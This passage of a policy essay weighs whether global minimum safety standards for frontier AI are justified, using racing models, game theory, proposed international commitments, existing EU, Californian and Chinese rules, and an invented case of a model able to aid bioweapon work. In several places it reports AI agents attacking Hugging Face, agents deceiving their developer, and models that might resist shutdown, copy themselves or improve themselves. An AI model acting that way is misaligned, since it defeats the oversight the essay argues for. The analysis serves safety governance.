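The premise is most convincing for contagious pathogens and programs that copy themselves, and less so for a poison gas or an attack on one city's water supply, where most of the victims would live in one country. Even then, the model that helped the attacker might come from abroad. Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* uses the premise to argue against Amodei, who wants democracies to coordinate before they try to bring in authoritarian states. A biological weapon made with a model's help would threaten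 people whatever their government's alliances.

Countries can still do a lot alone. They can stockpile vaccines, secure their networks and use AI to catch intruders, as Hugging Face did. These measures limit the damage from somebody else's model, but they don't make the model safer.

### How much risk the least careful developer adds

Suppose that each developer has some probability, p_i, of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year. Suppose also that the accidents are independent, so that one developer's accident makes another's neither more nor less likely. The probability of at least one accident somewhere is then

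1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

Here 1 − p_i is developer i's chance of getting through the year safely, and ∏ multiplies these chances across all developers. The product is the chance that every developer gets through safely, and subtracting it from 1 gives the chance that at least one doesn't.

The table applies the formula to five developers. The numbers are purely illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones.

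| Yearly risk of each developer | At least one accident in a year | At least one in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 0.5%, one at 10% | 11.8% | 71% |
| Four at 0.25%, one at 10% | 10.9% | 68% |
| Four at 0.5%, one at 1% | 3.0% | 26% |

Halving the risk from each of the four careful developers might cost them a great deal and would hardly change the total risk. Reducing the fifth developer's risk to 1% would remove about three quarters of the total, even though that developer would still be twice as dangerous as each of the others.

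Economists have studied an extreme version of this problem. In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), Jack Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island where each resident builds the sea wall along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest section, so everyone's protection depends on that section. Smallpox eradication was a real case. Every country remained at risk until the last natural outbreak ended, in Somalia in 1977, so rich countries had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones. Similarly, a careful AI developer might reduce total risk more by sharing its safety methods with a careless rival than by improving them further for itself.

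AI safety is only partly a weakest-link problem, because every developer adds some risk. Amodei (2026) also argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If he is right, careful developers could help protect everyone else from the careless one, and the table understates how much they can achieve.

The result also depends on the risk being concentrated in one developer. If all five had a risk of 2.5%, the total would again be about 12%, but four of them could cut it to about 7% by halving their own risk. It is hard to know which case is closer to the truth. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds at which a model needs extra caution, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), but they have no common benchmark, so outsiders can't easily compare them.

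### The race as a game

A simple game shows how competition might put careful developers at a disadvantage. Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or to go fast. Each cell of the table gives A's gain first, then B's. The numbers are again illustrative and leave out the harm to everyone else.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A goes fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

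If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by going fast. A therefore does better by going fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both go fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose an authority imposes a penalty of 2 on any developer that goes fast. Going fast then yields 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one, while caution still yields 3 and 0, so caution is the better choice whatever the rival does. With these numbers, any penalty above 1 would be enough if the authority always imposed it. If it caught only half of the offenders, a penalty of 2 would average 1 and caution would no longer be the better choice, so the argument depends heavily on enforcement.

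The penalty also has to apply to both. If only A's country imposes it, A becomes careful, B keeps racing, and A's gain falls from 1 to 0. The developer in front is then one that cuts corners. This is why the rule should cover every country that has a serious competitor, not only the countries most worried about safety.

Lee Kwang-hyung, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, thinks neither the United States nor China is willing to slow down first. He wants an international organisation to share minimum safety standards and verify how countries develop dangerous AI. But he also advises South Korea, which is behind both, to "press the accelerator". The difficulty is that a country can want a rule for everybody and still see no advantage in slowing down before the rule exists.

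### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a more detailed model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level. The fastest team wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

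Teams also differ in their enmity, which is how much they would mind losing to a rival. At an enmity of 0, a team is as happy with a rival's safe victory as with its own, while at 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. When the teams know one another's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. Within that limit, doubling the lead or halving the enmity doubles the safety level. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If it chose a higher level, the second team would gain by lowering its own safety level and overtaking it.

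A leader that slows down to work on safety loses its place if the delay outlasts its lead, and leads in AI are short. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei has said that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

The model also shows that more information can increase the danger. A team that knows a rival is just behind has more reason to cut corners than one that doesn't know where it stands. Any standard that begins with publishing test results could therefore make the race worse if nothing stops developers from responding by going faster.

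The model assumes the first team wins everything for good. In the real market, several companies sell similar AI systems and often overtake one another, so second place is worth much more than the model assumes. That should weaken the incentive to gamble, at least until companies believe the next step will be decisive. Recursive self-improvement could give them a reason to believe it.

### When reassurance would be enough

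The conclusion of the two-developer game changes if going fast against a careful rival brings 2 instead of 4, perhaps because the developer fears that an accident would ruin it too. Each developer then does best by doing what its rival does, which makes this an assurance game. Knowing that its rival will be careful is enough to make a developer careful, without any penalty. With these numbers, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful.

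Hirshleifer's islanders are in an assurance game. Once the neighbours have built high walls, each islander wants to match them, because a low section would flood their own land too. Coordinating on AI safety is harder because there is a prize for getting ahead.

If developers are in an assurance game, a standard would work mainly through inspections and shared evidence, and fines would matter less. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, a developer that learns a rival is careful sees only a chance to overtake it. Which game applies may differ between companies, and it could change after a serious accident. Lee thinks the United States and the Soviet Union began to cooperate over nuclear weapons once each understood that the weapons could destroy them both. In game terms, they came to see a lower payoff from racing.

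### Are the companies trapped?

In September 2026, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* rejected the premise that competition forces companies to be reckless. Bengio said the race is "not a law of nature" but the result of the companies' own choices. The companies say they would slow down if they could, and he answered that they can.

Altman, speaking at the same meeting, largely agreed. He said OpenAI does not believe it is "locked in a race" that forces it to make rash decisions, and that it has slowed down alone before, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Anthropic then gave an example by delaying the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment, though no rule required this. It also imposes a 14-day wait before using any newly trained model that advances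 the frontier to help research future models, except on safety work.

Amodei even thinks that competition can reward caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad tradeoff because rivals copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions, which are still far too weak.

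There is also evidence that AI companies are under real pressure to keep racing. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models within about a week of calling for a slower pace. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026), Joe Benton, who left a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that many safety researchers feel their companies are trapped. They believe that if the companies stop, less conscientious people will take their place, and if the companies carry on, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton's account doesn't prove that these beliefs are right, but the beliefs alone can keep a race going.

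A six-week delay shows that a company has some room for caution, but not that it could wait a year. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" given how close his rivals are. The premise is probably true in a weaker form, in which competition limits how careful a company can be but still leaves it a choice. Companies are therefore responsible for what they do before any rule exists.

Bengio said that the companies can slow down, but that nobody should count on it. In his view, governments need a binding rule even if every company is free to be careful, because a decision that affects everyone should not depend on what a few companies choose.

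### What the supporters ask for

At the Security Council, Bengio, Altman and Amodei all supported common rules, for somewhat different reasons. Bengio stressed that no state can contain the threat alone. He wants governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, and to require liability insurance. Developers would have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and safe to release.

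Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). He proposed that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. This is less strict than requiring zero risk, which would forbid every frontier model because no test can prove that a risk is zero. He also asked for shared ways of testing what models can do, judging how risky they are and keeping people in charge of them. Governments could then compare their findings and check whether everyone was complying. In a longer proposal published two days earlier, OpenAI argued that global standards would help with collective action problems, in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each is tempted not to, and could set "agreed-upon baselines"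 for the rigour of safeguards, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported.

Amodei told the Council that "no leader, no company and no nation can manage this alone". According to Stanciuc's *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (2026), he would begin with narrow agreements that every government could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* also quotes him asking for "common global standards for testing AI models" for misuse and loss of control. His reasoning relies on competition more than Bengio's does. In September he had warned of a commercial "race to the bottom" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.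 The companies would need the government's help even to do that, because agreements between competitors can break antitrust law.

Scientists had made a similar case two years before. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Bengio helps organise, bring together researchers from China and Western countries. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) treats AI safety as a public good, which in economics means something that benefits everybody, including those who did nothing to provide it. Each country therefore has a reason to leave the work to others. The statement calls for an international body to ensure that states adopt a "minimal set" of measures, including registration of models and tripwires, which are warning signs that set off an agreed response. States could make access to their markets depend on compliance, which would work like the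 penalty in the game. National rules could vary as long as countries could compare and recognise one another's, which makes the proposal close to a minimum standard in the strict sense.

In 2023 the Elders, a group of former presidents and other public figures founded by Nelson Mandela, asked for a multilateral response, "not just a series of uncoordinated national responses". They said the possible consequences were too catastrophic to let the industry regulate itself. They proposed a treaty and a new agency, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is an awkward model for a common minimum, because it recognises five states as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire the weapons. An AI rule that set the leading countries apart in the same way would not restrain the race between them.

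### A low minimum could license carelessness

Governments that disagree tend to settle on a rule they can all accept, and that rule may be weak. Developers could then treat meeting it as enough. When the *Titanic* sank in 1912, it carried more lifeboats than British law required, but they had room for only about half of the people on board. The rules dated from 1894 and did not distinguish among ships above 10,000 tons, and the *Titanic* was more than four times that size.

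The risk formula can quantify this objection. In the earlier example, four developers at 0.5% and one at 10% produce a total risk of 11.8%. If a standard allowed a risk of 1% and all five settled there, the total would fall to 4.9%, even though four of them had become less careful. If it allowed 3%, the total would be 14.1%, which is worse than with no standard. The break-even point is just under 2.5%. A minimum standard can therefore do net harm, but only if it is quite weak and the careful developers relax all the way down to it.

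Supporters reply that a minimum leaves countries free to require more. Amodei's legislative proposals follow this principle, and he opposes a broad federal override of state laws. The reply is right about the law, but it doesn't fully address the worry about developers' behaviour. A certificate that every company holds could make them all look equally safe, and a careful company would then lose some of the advantage in hiring and sales that Amodei's Race to the Top depends on. Publishing how well each company did, not just whether it passed, would preserve more of that advantage.

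Governments can also raise a minimum standard. In 1914, after about 1,500 people died in the sinking of the *Titanic*, they agreed on an international convention that required lifeboat places for everyone on board. An AI standard would need a timetable for revision so that governments don't wait for a disaster to raise it.

### Identical rules could spread identical mistakes

If every country requires the same test and the test misses a danger, every developer can release a dangerous model with official approval. This happened in aviation when many countries accepted the Boeing 737 MAX largely because the United States had certified it. A flaw in its flight-control software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 that killed 346 people.

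A shared flaw also violates the formula's assumption that accidents are independent. If five independent developers each have a 1% chance of an accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is 4.9%, and the chance that all five have one is one in ten billion. If their only danger is a flaw they all share, the chance of any accident falls to 1%, but every accident involves all five. Shared flaws could therefore make disasters rarer but much larger, which is worse when the purpose is to prevent the largest ones.

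The best reply is that countries can share a requirement without sharing a method. Governments could agree that developers must show that a model won't help to make a pathogen, and then have several institutes test for it in different ways. Countries that share a minimum can also still act on their own judgement, as China and the European Union did when they grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. Separate national rules would not remove the risk of a shared flaw either, since developers that train and monitor their models in similar ways can have the same flaw under different laws. However, the more the tests differ, the harder it is for countries to compare results, and comparison is one of the main reasons for having a standard.

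### Companies may want rules that burden their rivals

Lee suspects that the calls for restraint come from both real concern about the future and market leaders' wish to protect their position. Rules that raise barriers before latecomers catch up favour the companies already in front. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, says that laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules and shut out competitors, according to Freedom Bunker. He adds that Amodei does not say how to control the officials who could stop a model. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies".

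Some of this suspicion is reasonable. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping restrictions on exporting advanced chips there. A waiting period that applies equally to everyone would also tend to preserve the current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. But the critics have their own interests too, as a start-up founder and a Chinese state newspaper clearly do.

A company's motive doesn't show that its argument is false, and people who sell no models, such as Bengio and the Elders, make the same argument. Altman said that standards should not lock in incumbents and should support developers of both open and closed models, but this commits OpenAI to nothing until the rules are drafted. The objection is therefore strongest against the details of a standard, such as who writes the tests, who pays for them and which companies have to take them. Bengio's demand for scientific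 independence from the companies partly addresses it.

Exempting small developers would reduce the burden on newcomers, but it could also exempt the most dangerous developer. In the five-developer example, the developer with a 10% risk might well be a recent arrival with few safety staff. A fair exemption would have to end once a developer's models could cause catastrophic harm, however small the company is.

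## What a minimum standard would require of developers

Whether a standard can safely exempt small developers depends on how it identifies a dangerous model. Most proposals use thresholds, and a developer whose model crosses one takes on further duties, such as outside testing, tighter security or a halt.

Six proposals contain most of the requirements now under discussion. The oldest is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The IDAIS consensus on safety as a public good, known as the Venice statement, followed that September, and Gardels reprints it in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier treaty proposals and drafts a conditional treaty under which inspectors could pause the development of very large models if the risks were unacceptable. The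 other three date from autumn 2026: Amodei's two essays on pacing the frontier, Guterres's Bridgetown proposal and the four safeguards that Burnham wants in the Manchester Compact.

### Risk thresholds

Under a risk threshold, a developer must state in advance which result would oblige it to add safeguards or stop. It therefore makes that decision before any disaster begins, and before it has spent heavily on a model it is eager to sell.

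Compute thresholds determine which models a rule covers. Scholefield and colleagues describe them as an initial filter, since regulators can measure computation fairly easily and a model's abilities tend to grow with it. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed regulating models trained with more than 10²¹ operations, while Robert Trager and colleagues suggested 10²⁴. EU law presumes a systemic risk above 10²⁵, and California's rules start at 10²⁶, which is 100,000 times the lowest figure. Another draft treaty, by Tolga Bilge, would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of California's threshold.

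As training methods become more efficient, developers can train increasingly capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments review the threshold at least annually. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think it may need revising every couple of months, which is much more often than governments usually amend treaties.

Capability thresholds determine what a developer must do. The Venice statement has two levels of threshold. Red lines mark abilities that no system may have, such as copying or improving itself without human involvement or helping to build weapons of mass destruction. Early-warning thresholds are set below the red lines, and a model that stays under them needs only limited testing. The gap between the two is a safety margin, which works only if models cross it slowly enough for someone to notice. A model could pass both the early-warning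 threshold and the red line between one test and the next if its capabilities jumped as they did from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range.

A company that sets its own thresholds can set them too high, or raise them when a model approaches them. The Seoul commitments allow this because each company chooses the level of risk it considers intolerable.

### Capability evaluation before release and during training

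In the biological scenario, the danger arises when a model helps somebody work out why an experiment failed. A capability evaluation is meant to detect that ability before anyone outside the company can use it. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for American law under which developers would test each model for four named categories of risk and publish a summary of the results.

Testing just before release is too late for some dangers. Companies use new models internally for weeks or months, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came mostly from a model that OpenAI never meant to sell. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that risks now emerge earlier, during development. Amodei would therefore require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model or uses one internally, according to Common Dreams'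 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Developers can also test unfinished versions during training. Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, called for tests whenever the effective computation behind a model had quadrupled.

People disagree about who should have to prove that a model is safe or dangerous. Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that passing a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, though a model that fails is probably safe in that respect. He wants tests whose results would convince policymakers and the public, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead make the developer supply positive evidence that its model is safe.

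The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear. A regulator who had to prove the danger first could not have ordered the safeguards that Anthropic added to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

For the most capable models, the Venice statement calls for a safety case in addition to testing. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's design makes harm unlikely. Engineers in other dangerous industries already prepare them. To make this argument, a developer must explain why its safeguards should work, whereas a test result shows only that they worked during the test. But the developer wants approval, and an unskilled or overworked regulator may accept a bad argument.

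### Independent evaluation

A developer has reasons to interpret an unclear result in its own favour, especially if a rival is about to release something. Independent evaluators repeat or inspect the developer's work at the same point in the sequence leading to harm, and should catch dangers the developer missed or did not want to find. The Venice statement would give auditors access to a developer's staff, systems and records, because they can learn little about how the company trained a model from the finished model alone.

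Under the first step of Amodei's September plan, a team of outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Such evaluators might have questioned OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its hacking test continue after an alert.

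Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to admit such teams. thezvi welcomes this but writes that neither has delivered fully employee-like access, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect. He also asks what happens after a bad finding, since a test does little good if the company can ignore the result. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei's second essay addresses this problem by proposing that government agencies or testers they license examine models for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, and that the government be able to block a release, or even training and internal use, through a defined administrative procedure.

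Hot Air, a conservative opinion site hostile to the plan, argues that the evaluators would come from a small circle of organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The site is wrong to treat those ties as proof of bad faith, but its worry about independence is fair. Few people can test frontier models, and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Government licensing of evaluators would help if it came with rules on funding and former employers.

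### Protecting the parameters from theft

A thief who has a model's parameters can use it as freely as an open-weight model, so securing them closes one way for weapons-makers and hackers to get round every other precaution. Security also makes it harder for a system to copy itself to machines its developer doesn't control, which is a step in loss of control. Developers would have to limit which staff can reach the parameters, watch for large transfers of data out of their networks, and guard against employees who might steal or be blackmailed. In Amodei's version of the standard, hired attackers would also test these protections.

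The Seoul signatories promised to protect unreleased parameters from outsiders and insiders. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar requirement, but the minimum it sets covers only insiders and non-state attackers such as criminals, not state intelligence services, which are much harder to defend against. The Code also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose parameters are already free to download. This is reasonable because nobody needs to steal the weaker model, but the exemption will cover more models as open-weight models improve.

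Security rules don't help once a developer publishes a model's parameters. A standard that covered theft but not open-weight release would penalize one company for letting a dangerous model be stolen while allowing another to publish one.

### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting is meant to prevent the next incident by telling other developers and governments what to look for. Xinhua reported that Guterres also wants countries to be more open about near misses. The aviation industry has learned a great deal from reports of near misses, because they are far more common than crashes and often have the same causes.

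A reporting deadline usually starts when the developer discovers an incident, and the Hugging Face attack shows a weakness in this approach. OpenAI disclosed its part a day after discovering it, which would satisfy almost any deadline, but it had been missing warning signs since late May. A shorter deadline for serious incidents would have made no difference, whereas an obligation to report near misses might have brought the first of those signs to somebody's attention before the attack.

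Someone competent also has to receive the report. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to figures from Gill in Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. Even if a warning reached every government on the same day, it would be almost useless to some of them.

### Stopping a model

The ability to intervene is the last defence in the loss-of-control sequence, and it also lets a developer cut off a user who is planning an attack. The Venice statement suggests automatic checks that the assumptions of the safety case still hold, with a safe shutdown if somebody runs the model in conditions it was not designed for. Somebody must also have the authority to stop a run and be willing to use it. OpenAI could have stopped its tests in June, but its staff advised against it.

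Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, told the Bridgetown summit that governments buying AI services must be able to stop using a model as a condition of the sale, allAfrica reported. A small state that runs its ports or tax office on a foreign model has good reason to ask for this. But it would not have helped Australia, because the OpenAI agent that entered its government website in June came from outside. Turning off a model also becomes more disruptive as a country depends on it more, so an official may hesitate for too long.

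Shutdown also works only if the model doesn't resist and hasn't escaped. AISI wrote in the letter Burnham asked it to publish that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Requiring a working off-switch for such systems doesn't guarantee that developers can build one.

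### Slowing recursive self-improvement

If AI systems build their successors faster than people can test them, all the requirements above fail together. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced ones, which would give testers time to look for hidden faults. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes is far below Amodei's proposed legal minimum.

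The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from a decisive level of capability. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days, while a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. Amodei himself wrote in September that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. On Häggström's assumption, the legal requirement would provide about the low end of that range, and the voluntary wait would provide less than three months.

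Both totals are upper limits, because human researchers and older models would keep working during each wait. Anthropic's rule also permits safety research, and a company could describe capability research that way because the two often overlap. Better tools for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, would serve both. Amodei's last principle would add safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further, and these would last as long as the problem did. The Venice red line is stricter, since it rules out any system that can improve itself autonomously.

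### How the proposals compare

A dash in the table means that the main terms of a proposal don't include the requirement.

| | Seoul commitments (2024) | Venice statement (2024) | Conditional treaty, Scholefield and colleagues (2025) | Both essays, Amodei (2026) | Bridgetown proposal (2026) | Manchester Compact (planned for 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk thresholds | Each company sets its own | Shared red lines and early warnings | Compute threshold | Required before further advances | — | — |
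| Capability evaluation | Before release, and during training "as appropriate" | Regular, and before release | Audits of models | Before training, internal use and release | Common approaches to testing | — |
| Independent evaluation | Outside red teams; no required audit | Audits before release | By a network of AI security institutes | By government or licensed testers, and by teams inside companies | Yes | Yes |
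| Protection of parameters | Yes | — | Security audits | Yes, with test attacks | — | Only a general aim to keep AI from bad actors |
| Incident reporting | Information sharing | Yes | — | Yes, in public | Openness about incidents and near misses | Yes, quickly |
| Power to stop | Company promises to halt if it can't control the risk | Automatic shutdown; experts may have to approve further training | Institutes can pause development | Government can block release, training and internal use | — | People can step in |
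| Limit on self-improvement | — | Red line | — | Waiting period | — | — |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Advice to governments | Binding on members if adopted | Proposed as law; Anthropic follows parts voluntarily | Not a treaty | Undecided |

The proposals that governments are discussing are the vaguest. Independent evaluation is the requirement they most clearly share with the detailed proposals, followed by incident reporting. Neither Guterres nor Burnham has proposed a threshold. Burnham called recursive self-improvement a dangerous tipping point, according to the Prime Minister's Office, but the four safeguards in the same announcement do not limit it. Guterres's proposal includes support so that every country can apply the measures, an important element that company-focused plans tend to neglect.

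The British plan may become more precise. According to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Chris Elmore, a Foreign Office minister, said on 27 November that the government would give full details of its G20 priorities after the Miami summit. AISI, which is preparing the technical material, says it isn't seeking to mandate requirements, but that the practices it develops could later inform formal standards.

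### How many companies kept the Seoul promise

The Seoul commitments are the best available test of what companies do when nobody can compel them. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. Tech Monitor reported that they also agreed to end work on a model if they could not control its risks. Bengio welcomed the promises but said formal regulation would have to back them up, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. Four more companies joined later, and the British government last added names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened.

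By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, six of the twenty had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They were 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework limited to AI that runs on its devices. The other twelve had published frameworks. The latest count, in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, was still twelve in June 2026, though METR may have made it earlier.

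Twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) published the framework they had promised, although the commitment required only a document. The twelve include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the frameworks cover most American frontier development. None of the three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, Minimax and Zhipu, had published one, and DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed.

### Duties already in force

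The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A provider whose model poses a systemic risk must evaluate it, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents. A company that follows the Code of Practice, which turns these duties into procedures, writes a safety framework, sends the AI Office a report on each model and normally brings in outside evaluators. Its first report on an incident is due within two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death. Mistral signed the Code in 2025, so it had to give the AI Office a framework even while it had not published the one it promised in Seoul. Meta refused to sign, but it must still comply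 with the Act.

How far the reporting duty extends depends partly on interpretation. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* favours reading the duty according to its purpose, and notes that official guidelines count breaches of a model or its physical infrastructure as reportable. But the Act mainly concerns models on the European market, so it probably would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased research model.

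California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, which turns the central Seoul promise into law. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must publish a report with each new model. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

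SB 53 has two weaknesses that matter for a global minimum. First, it counts theft of a model's parameters or loss of control as an incident only if somebody dies or is injured. The attack on Hugging Face hurt nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which lawyers could argue about for months. Second, each company writes the framework it has to follow. thezvi notes that Anthropic prepared a framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document to comply with the law and follow another in practice.

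China controls release more tightly. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion must first pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The measures don't cover models that a company only develops or uses internally. The assessment mostly concerns content. Under a technical standard from 2024, testers were to ask a model at least 1,000 questions and accept it if at least 90% of the answers were satisfactory. That threshold may be reasonable for offensive or politically forbidden text, but a model that helped with a pathogen one time in ten would be a disaster. China's cyberspace regulator published a safety framework in 2025 that discusses loss of control and weapons, but companies don't have to follow it.

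Today's rules therefore overlap, but unevenly. A large American developer that sells in Europe must already have a written framework, assess the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, secure its models and report serious incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that New York law also requires frameworks and published test results, and proposes regular risk reports and independent evaluators as the next step. China requires approval before release, which Europe and California do not, but uses it mainly for other purposes. None of these three jurisdictions limits recursive self-improvement.

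### A model that can help make a biological weapon

In this invented example, a company plans a new general-purpose model and expects to use 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train it. No one yet knows that the finished model will be able to guide a novice through the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus.

Whether any rule applies depends on the threshold the standard uses. At this size, the model exceeds the EU threshold but falls well below California's, and Bilge's treaty would forbid it. If the standard used California's threshold, the company could train and release the model without meeting any requirements. If it used the EU's, the company would assess the risk before training. Its previous model gave no useful help with viruses, so the assessment would probably predict a low risk and training would begin.

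Halfway through, a test shows the unfinished model answering laboratory questions as well as a specialist. This crosses an early-warning threshold, so the company has to find out whether the model would help a real novice. It organises a trial with harmless microbes. If 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone and 10% with the model, the trial would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as Active Site recruited in 2025. A smaller trial could easily miss a doubling, and a regulator who needed proof of danger would then have to let the company continue. If the burden of proof were on the developer, an unclear result would be enough to require safeguards.

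If the company runs a large enough trial and finds the effect, it must then protect the model's parameters to a higher standard. Until it has done so, someone could steal the unfinished model, which would have no safeguards. A good standard would therefore require the stronger security as soon as the model crossed the early-warning threshold, without waiting for the trial.

Next the company trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a second program that blocks them. Outside evaluators then try to get past both. If the company's tests and the evaluators' tests each miss a serious weakness one time in five, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss it only one time in 25. If the evaluators repeat the company's tests, the figure stays close to one in five.

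If the evaluators found a way through the model's safeguards, officials could stop the release under Amodei's plan or the conditional treaty until the company had fixed the weakness. In Europe, the AI Office could order the company to reduce the risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. California would require the company only to follow its own framework, and only if the model were large enough to be covered. Under the Seoul commitments, which are voluntary, the company would decide for itself what to do.

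After fixing the model, the company offers it through an app. Most people who ask for help with a pathogen are refused, and monitoring flags those who keep trying. A careful attacker could still split the work into innocent-looking questions and spread them across several accounts or several companies' models. If one company notices and reports this, the others can search their own records for the same pattern. The report could stop the attack if it comes while the attackers are still in the laboratory, but after they release a contagious virus, it could only help prevent the next attack.

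If the company had wanted to publish the parameters instead, the standard would have had to forbid it, because neither safeguard would work after publication. Even then, a rival in a country outside the agreement could publish a comparable model a few months later.

The model might also do harm through its successor. Without a waiting period, the company could use the model to help develop the next one on the day training ended, before evaluators had started testing it. The successor could learn the same laboratory skills from the model, and engineers would have to build and test the safeguards again for a more capable system.

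## The case for national rules and proven harms instead

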